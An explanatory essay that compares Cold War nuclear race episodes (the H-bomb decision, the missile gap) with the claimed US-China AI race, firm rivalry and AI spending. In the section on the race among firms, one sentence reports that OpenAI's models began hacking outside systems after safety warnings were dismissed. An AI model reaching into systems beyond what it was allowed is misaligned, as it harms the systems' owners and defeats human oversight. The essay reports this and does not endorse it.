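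Soviet leaders hoped to keep their first nuclear test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own work, according to *JOE-1* (2009), a history based on declassified documents. They did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting nuclear tests. Truman announced the explosion in September 1949, and the United States sped up its work, as Stalin's government had feared.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

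Most proposals for a response involved more and better fission bombs, but Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and their allies wanted a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no theoretical limit.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It expected the bomb to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing ones, enough to devastate hundreds of square miles, so the destruction could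 not be confined to military targets.

All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect another country's test.

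The committee considered that the Soviets might go ahead anyway. The majority argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building theirs, and that if they ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee recommended studying how to produce more material for bombs and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not proposing to disarm.

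The commissioners were more evenly divided. In November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, which appears in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Three of the five opposed developing the bomb at that time. All five accepted that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build it about as quickly as the United States. They also agreed that if both countries went ahead, the arms race would intensify "in a new way".

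Gordon Dean, on the losing side of that vote, argued that giving up the weapon publicly could give the Soviet Union a monopoly, would alarm Western Europe and would have no good effect on the Kremlin. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls and to build the bomb if the approach failed. Henry Smyth, who voted with the majority, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

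Truman sided with the advocates. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued on 31 January, he announced that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The same day, he ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. That review led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a large military build-up.

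When Truman committed the country to developing a hydrogen bomb, because he feared what the Soviets might achieve, nobody knew how to make one. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that made it work in 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952, despite a proposal to postpone it.

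This time both countries were racing. York found that they had started high-priority hydrogen bomb programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. He then asked what would have happened if the United States had held back, as its advisers recommended, and the Soviets had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did in reality. The Americans would have begun a crash programme after a smaller Soviet test in August 1953 and had their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because it takes years to turn a first test into a large stockpile.

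York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have been delayed longer, until 1957 or 1958. The American test of 1952 had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Without that test, they would have had to arrive at the design on their own. In the meantime, the United States would have had a fission bomb with a yield of 500 kilotons, equal to half a million tons of TNT.

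Andrei Sakharov, who did much to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would probably have failed, since Stalin might have signed it and carried on in secret. This would not undermine York's argument, because York assumed that the Soviets would carry on. He claimed only that waiting would have been fairly safe and would have offered a small chance of delaying the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limits, were in power.

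A weakness of York's reconstruction is that it compares test dates and explosive yields, whereas Dean was also worried about confidence in Western Europe. A chronology of tests cannot show how allied governments would have reacted if the United States had publicly renounced the weapon in 1950 and kept to that until August 1953.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American estimates erred in the other direction, putting the Soviet long-range bomber fleet in the hundreds from 1954 to 1957. Over the same period, Belfield writes, the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the Soviet count covers a single type of aircraft and the American one includes medium-range bombers. Still, the large Soviet fleet never appeared, and in 1972 American intelligence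 counted only 195 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers.

Fear of a missile gap began in 1957. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. The fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961.

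As those dates approached, the estimates fell. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the forecasts that each part of the intelligence community made in 1960. Records published by the State Department give the June 1961 figure, which officials soon considered too high. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) contains the last revision, with some lines still blacked out.

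| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs or launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | not given |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This does not prove that anyone distorted the evidence. The Air Force had technical reasons for its dissent, such as continued test firings of the first Soviet ICBM, but it also argued that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Khrushchev encouraged such reasoning by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

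Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, later gave a much lower number in *The Doomsday Machine*. He recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty. Belfield attributes the figure of four to the June 1961 estimate, but that estimate gave 50–100 launchers. The September document does not give a total of four either.

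Ellsberg's number, four, appears in the September document's passage on Plesetsk. The analysts believed that the site might have as few as two launchers and that "four or more is also possible", though they had not confirmed that it had any. Their official estimate for the whole force was 10 to 25 launchers. The lower figure allowed for a token force at the Soviet test range and perhaps Plesetsk. The upper figure allowed for sites they had not found, since they had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas. Ellsberg's number therefore seems to describe only Plesetsk, the one site thought to be operational, while the official range includes launchers the analysts might have missed. He was also writing decades later and may have mixed in what he learned afterwards.

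Ellsberg was right on the main point. If the Soviets had four missiles, the United States would have had a ten-to-one advantage. If they had 10 to 25, that advantage would have fallen to between 4 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. Most of the intelligence community saw only a limited threat to US-based American nuclear forces at either level.

He also concluded that Khrushchev had given up the crash effort he would have needed for a first strike and probably had no programme of world conquest. The September document supports the claim about a first strike better than the claim about world conquest. Its analysts thought that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to move quickly to a smaller model. In the first nine months of 1961 the Soviets made 26 test launches of new vehicles. They also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles,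 most of them within reach of targets in Europe.

The Soviet Union had only postponed its ICBM build-up. By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. American analysts had overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, then tended to underestimate them through the 1960s. A CIA history, *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, attributes the underestimates to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. Part of the later Soviet build-up was therefore a response to missiles that the United States had built while it feared a gap.

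### Belfield's warning and the replies

Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, draws a warning about AI from two of these episodes. He argues that in both the 1940s and the 1950s, talented and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy for survival. They urged a crash programme and then worked on it. The enemy had decided against a similar programme, so the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He suggests that the atomic bomb arrived perhaps a decade early and the ICBM build-up about five years early. He adds that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953.

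He fears that AI researchers will repeat the mistake. They may come to believe in an "AGI gap", in which a dangerous rival has more than a 10% chance of building AGI first, and support an American crash programme in response. He advises them to make sure the race is real before joining it, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that such programmes cannot succeed without the experts.

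One reader who replied to the essay argued that scepticism was not obviously the right response to uncertainty in 1942, because even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb justified an expensive precaution. Belfield agreed that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible given the information available.

However, the insurance argument justifies the Manhattan Project better than the missile programme. Insurance does not normally increase the risk it covers, but extra American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own. Even for the Manhattan Project, the argument does not explain why work continued at full speed after November 1944, when the chance of a German bomb had fallen almost to zero.

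The other objection was that Belfield had picked cases that fitted his argument. He mentions that the United States underestimated the first Soviet bomb but draws no lesson from it, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was real. He answered that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out whether countries overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them. That is a fair description of the essay, so it can't show how likely it is that a rival in AI is racing.

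His dates are also uncertain. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. Britain had made a serious case for a bomb before the Americans committed themselves, and Stalin had authorised a small project during the war. Barak notes that Hiroshima led Stalin to expand that project massively. The American programme therefore did speed up the Soviet one.

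These events look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Groves had reports of missing uranium and could not prove that no hidden factory existed. The analysts of 1958 were forecasting a force that the Soviets could have built. Historians know how each story ended, but they still rely largely on memoirs and partial records for the Soviet side. They also cannot test whether Stalin would have responded to restraint in kind.

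Belfield observes that in 1944 and again in 1961, the United States received good evidence that its rival was far behind, but neither American programme slowed down. By then each programme had factories, staff and new purposes. Evidence about a rival is therefore most useful before a crash programme begins, when it can still affect the decision to start one.

For AI, Belfield suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, unusual government spending, and large concentrations of computing power. Some of this monitoring is easier than in 1958, because companies release many of their models to the public. But counting launchers was enough to disprove the missile gap only because a launcher has a single purpose, and a count of data centres would not show what a rival intends to do with them.

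## What official plans and model rankings show

The governments and companies competing in AI have not released their internal records, so the evidence on whether the United States and China are racing to AGI comes from published plans, leaders' statements and the scores of models that outsiders can test. Both governments want to lead in AI and use it in their armed forces, but neither one's main published plan sets out to be first to AGI. Several companies do aim at AGI, and they are racing each other.

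### What Washington means by a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the plainest official call for a race to AGI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the project to have a "DX" rating, which means suppliers fill a defence project's orders before other customers'. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

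The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part comes close to describing superintelligence, which is a larger and more dangerous goal. The report's introduction lists AI with aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries in which China seeks self-sufficiency and dominance. That is evidence of an industrial policy, which a country can have without a project to build AGI.

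The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The introduction does not mention AGI. To win, officials proposed cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies faster, and getting allies to use American technology. They thought the main bottleneck was slow adoption by large organisations rather than a lack of good models.

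President Trump's economists made a similar choice. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to create AGI or superintelligence. It then largely leaves the implications of AGI out of its analysis, on the grounds that AI able to do every human task would produce explosive growth and a very different world. This omission suggests that reaching AGI first is not the government's whole strategy.

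The military version is blunter. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not fixed by law. He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, so Hegseth was openly trading safety for speed, the trade-off that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

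The phrase "AI arms race" appears once in the memorandum, in a paragraph about designing military systems so that engineers can swap parts quickly. The projects Hegseth launched include AI agents to help manage battles and AI models for the department's three million staff. All of this concerns how fast the armed forces adopt AI that companies have already built. The unclassified text does not mention China or estimate what any adversary has. New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance* reports that in a speech that month, Hegseth described America's adversaries as "running a wartime arms race".

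Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's current five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. "Arms race" fits military AI better than it fits the rest of the field, because each side is equipping its forces against the other and can cite the other's documents as a reason to continue.

In September 2026 Trump used the race as an argument against slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also thought winning would help deal with the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that an emergency attempt to regulate AI would mean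 losing the race to China (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

Trump repeated his slogan on 29 September, this time about the race for superintelligence, according to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), which cites CNN. On the same day, he signed an order telling the federal government to call AI in general "Super Intelligence". The slogan may therefore have meant no more than it had two weeks earlier, though it sounds like a declaration that the United States is racing to superintelligence.

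His policy has not always matched his slogan. Earlier in 2026 he postponed an order on AI because it might hurt the country's ability to compete with China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Rendall and colleagues point out that his administration also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which a government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to do.

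### What Beijing has written down

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026 for the years to 2030, commits to "explore development paths" for AGI. According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, this is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium's analysts suggest that Beijing is not yet convinced that enlarging current models is the only way to more general AI, and that it may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

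The plan gives much more attention to putting AI to use. It largely restates the AI+ Initiative, an August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that many passages are nearly identical. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a 2026 commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, found the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose AI companies were doing so well. On safety, the plan follows President Xi Jinping's 2025 signals and concentrates on general institutions rather than particular dangers.

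Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, partly because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to it. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the idea of an AI race. He concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

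However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's aim. The government's ambitions have grown too. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies. One researcher it quotes recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought of themselves as catching up.

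Trivium's analysts connect the same phrase, "extraordinary measures", with technological self-reliance, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. The text does not show whether China wants this because it plans to overtake the United States or because it fears that Washington will cut off its supplies. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati thinks that China is betting on both self-reliance and wide use of AI, and that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

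Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore seems too strong if it covers companies as well as the state, since Wu and Liang chose their own goals. It is more plausible for the government, but a policy of promoting wide use of AI still trains engineers and pays for data centres that a later push for AGI would need. Soviet leaders put off their missile build-up in the late 1950s and completed it a decade later, and the Chinese government could change course in the same way. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will make such a change more likely.

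### How far behind the Chinese models are

In January 2026 Trump claimed that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Tuquero (2026) rated this half true in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*. Experts and industry leaders put Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, though the United States had a commanding lead in chip quality and quantity. According to Caixin, Chinese developers had made 7 of the 28 highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 10 March. The index combines several tests into one score.

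In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six or seven months for Z.ai's model, but only in hacking. The January figure was a general judgement about Chinese models, so comparing the two does not show that the gap had widened. Counting a country's places in a ranking is cruder than either figure, because it shows how many good models the country has but not how far its best one trails the leader.

A lag measured in months also does not show how large the capability gap is. The top score on Epoch AI's general index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a model six months behind is about 7 points behind. At 6 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, it would be 3 points behind. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap more than doubles.

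Outsiders can test only the models that companies release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, referred in September to unreleased American models that might be "scary enough" to justify slowing down. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap between the two countries is wider than the gap between their released models.

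Another uncertainty is how the Chinese models got so good. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all face accusations of large-scale distillation, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. If the accusations are right, a small gap in scores exaggerates what these companies could do alone, and they could follow closely for years without being able to take the lead.

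The size of the gap matters because people on several sides of the debate propose using it up. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as American companies lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he warned, those projects could take the lead and China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His argument resembles Armstrong's model, in which a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions. Amodei's rule would allow a delay of about half a year, based on Epoch AI's October figure.

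Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, drew the opposite lesson from the same premise in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard first and build a lead it could "cash in" for safety work later. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the lead became decisive and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. The second objection also applies to Amodei's version unless the companies slow down now.

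Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model also does not supply the minerals, factories and trained units that drones require. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, according to available estimates, which define data centres in different ways. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is in a specific capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack that the other side can neither detect nor recover from.

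Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet he assumes that China's systems will obey the Chinese government. The objection has some force, although Amodei did mention that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI too. Bauschard also worries that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

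If distillation is as common as its critics allege, Amodei's rule may be too strict. If American releases slowed, Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from and would probably slow down somewhat too. The United States could then pause for longer than its measured lead without losing it. Nobody has published an estimate of how large this effect would be.

### The race among firms

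There is a much stronger case that American AI companies are racing each other than that the US and Chinese governments are. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the events of 29 September to show how this competition works. At its developer conference, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. While its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the main speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same week, investors were reading a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic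 or existential risks to humanity".

One day's news cannot prove that OpenAI rushed its products out because of a rival, since companies usually set the dates of such conferences well in advance. The reported warnings are better evidence about safety, but they do not show whether executives ignored them because of fear of competitors, demand from customers or misjudgement. Government buyers also add some pressure. Hegseth made quick delivery of the latest models a primary criterion for future purchases, which rewards suppliers that can update often.

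The executives have publicly admitted that the pace worries them. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they shared his concerns. Altman added that OpenAI had discussed pausing tests and that he would delay its stock market listing until at least 2027. Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices, whatever other companies did. But he also wanted governments to cooperate, and said the length of any slowdown should depend on the lead over China.

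In a reply quoted by WYSO, Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed permission. He suspected that their motives were partly selfish, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. If he is right, that is a reason to expect more caution from the companies, whether or not they are sincere. But his advice leaves out the risks of slowing down alone. A company that pauses may lose its customers to one that does not, and the public gains little safety if the work just moves to a less careful developer. An executive can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going.

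The same companies stand to gain from talk of a race with China. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for a competitive policy comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would help Meta by reducing the rules it faces at home and weakening its competitors abroad.

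People who benefit from a claim can still be right. The US Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles but also had some technical grounds for them, and the way to test the estimates was to look for the missiles. Claims about China should also be checked against evidence. Company leaders use foreign competition to argue for different things. Zuckerberg cites foreign rivals as a reason to speed up, while Amodei wants a slowdown and uses China to set its limit. Politicians also benefit from citing China. Trump and Johnson both did so in response to calls for regulation, which let them avoid saying which regulations they would accept.

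### Compared with the evidence on the Soviet Union

American analysts in the 1950s had to guess at Soviet uranium production from shipments of calcium, and at missile numbers from incomplete coverage of the likely sites. Today, anyone with enough computing power can download a leading Chinese AI model and measure what it does. This makes an error as large as the missile gap less likely for released models, but it does not help with systems that companies or armies keep to themselves.

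Evidence about intentions has improved less. Khrushchev boasted about missile production to impress foreigners, whereas a five-year plan also guides how Chinese officials direct money and effort, so a false one would mislead the government's own staff. That is a reason to take the plan's emphasis on wide use of AI seriously. The plan could still leave out a secret project, as published American plans in 1943 left out the Manhattan Project.

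The US government evidently thinks public documents are not enough. In the Action Plan, the White House told intelligence agencies and other departments to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security, and to regularly compare how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Their findings are not public, but outsiders can watch for one of Belfield's warning signs, researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Several leading Chinese companies, however, release their models' weights. This makes a secret sprint by those companies less likely, but it tells outsiders nothing about a separate state laboratory.

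## What the budgets show

Budgets are a better guide than speeches to how hard a government or company is trying, and to who could stop the work by refusing to pay, because enriching uranium or filling a data centre with chips is far more expensive than announcing a race. The Manhattan Project was entirely publicly funded and cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. Four American technology companies expect to spend more than five times that share in 2026. The Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project at its launch, costs less than 1% of what they are spending.

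### Where the two billion dollars went

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in the prices of the time. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks the sum down by site. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 63% and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 21%, so more than four-fifths of the money went on producing material for the bombs. Los Alamos, where scientists designed them, took 4%. (Ord's figure of 60% for Oak Ridge is lower because he adds what the air forces spent on bombers and training.)

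Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went to building plants rather than running them. At the gaseous diffusion plant in Oak Ridge, the most expensive one, the share was 89%. The project had made four bombs by the end of the war, at an average cost that Brookings puts at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. A fifth bomb would have cost less than that average because the factories already existed. A data centre is similar, since its owner can use it to train one model after another.

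*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the peak workforce at 125,310 in June 1944, based on a once-secret personnel report. That figure covers only contractors' staff, and adding several thousand soldiers brings it closer to the 130,000 that other historians give. Conditions were so bad that about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb at some point before the war ended. The Soviet Union, though much poorer, later made an effort of the same size, using about 600,000 people, a similar share of its population.

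The planners had expected to spend far less. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final cost (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an even earlier estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. The overrun caused little trouble in Washington, partly because officials hid the project from most of Congress and partly because its cost looked small beside that of the war. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending.

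### The bomb's share of the economy

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP differ by a factor of eight. Ord gives about one two-thousandth (0.05%) at its peak in one part of his report and 0.4% for 1944 in another. The Congressional Research Service also gives 0.4% for the peak year.

The Manhattan Project's monthly accounts add up to $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945. Stan Norris copied the accounts from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission into a reply to Wellerstein's article on the workforce. American GDP was about $224 billion in 1944, so the project's spending was 0.42% of GDP that year. It was 0.01% in 1942, 0.17% in 1943 and 0.27% in 1945.

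The lower figure probably comes from dividing one month's spending by a full year's GDP. In August 1944, the most expensive month, the project spent $111 million, which is almost exactly a two-thousandth of that year's GDP. Kept up for twelve months, the same rate would have taken 0.6%. Ord does not show his working, so this is a guess, but it explains the number. (The Congressional Research Service has a slip of its own. It names 1946 as the peak year, when spending was only $281 million.)

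The Cold War build-up cost far more than the first bombs. *Atomic Audit*, a study of all US spending on nuclear weapons, found that the country spent at least $5.48 trillion on them from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* adds about $340 billion for dismantling weapons and cleaning up in later years. Spending to August 1945 was $20 billion in the same dollars, less than half a percent of the total. The rest paid for an arsenal that at one point exceeded 32,000 weapons, the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them, and defences against enemy nuclear weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning*, nuclear weapons accounted for about 29% of all US military spending in those years. That was roughly 2.5% of everything the country produced.

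### What the largest AI spenders are paying

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for the big technology companies now means mainly data centres and chips. In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion that year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

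The 2026 total equals roughly 2.3% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion. But some of that money has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and the rest went to its other businesses. Some of the total is also spent on building outside the United States. On the other hand, the companies lease a growing number of data centres, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) warns that the published figures may increasingly miss these. The paper also points out that much of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds less to American GDP than its size suggests.

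*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a narrower estimate, with investment in American AI data centres at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Her organisation, Epoch AI, takes national statistics on computer purchases, projects the 2015–22 trend forward and attributes everything above it to AI. It then adds data centre construction and networking equipment. The method could mislead if companies have cut back on ordinary office computers to pay for AI.

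Timing explains some of the gap between 0.8% and 2.3%. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent about $130 billion in the first quarter, a yearly rate of 1.7% of GDP, and over $210 billion in the third. If AI construction in the United States grew at the same rate, it had reached about 1.3% of GDP by the autumn. That is three times the Manhattan Project's share in 1944, and probably the fairest comparison between the two.

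### The turn to debt

For years these companies could pay for their data centres out of what they earned, and in 2025 they had $163 billion left over after capital expenditure. Yet they added nearly $117 billion in debt and leases that year, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026), and might add close to $200 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald found that by the autumn the four had $62 billion left over from the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year before, and that Amazon, Google and Meta had all spent more in the latest quarter than they took in.

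PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds the software company Oracle to the group. The five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one analyst expects the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. That forecast looks low, because if Fitzgerald is right about 2027, the companies will have spent more than $1.7 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone.

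### Public money for AI

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 federal agencies, including research awards, scientific data and the use of government laboratories. The projects address problems such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components, and none aims to build AGI. Companies and other partners had promised a further $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Industry's commitments reached $2.5 billion by November, much of it in computing time and access to models.

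Congress has been unenthusiastic about funding Genesis. The Energy Department asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the office that runs it, to be moved from the department's Office of Science. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the House bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science more than the president had asked for. The Senate's draft allows about $468 million for Genesis across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The department's request also included $32.8 billion for the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, 27 times as much as for the AI office.

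The Pentagon is on course to put over $200 million into Genesis in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures leave out the AI that the armed forces buy for their own use. The president's budget would cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That $4.8 billion cut is almost as large as the total the agencies have promised to Genesis. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Liu (2026) quotes a former White House science official who is worried about the cut.

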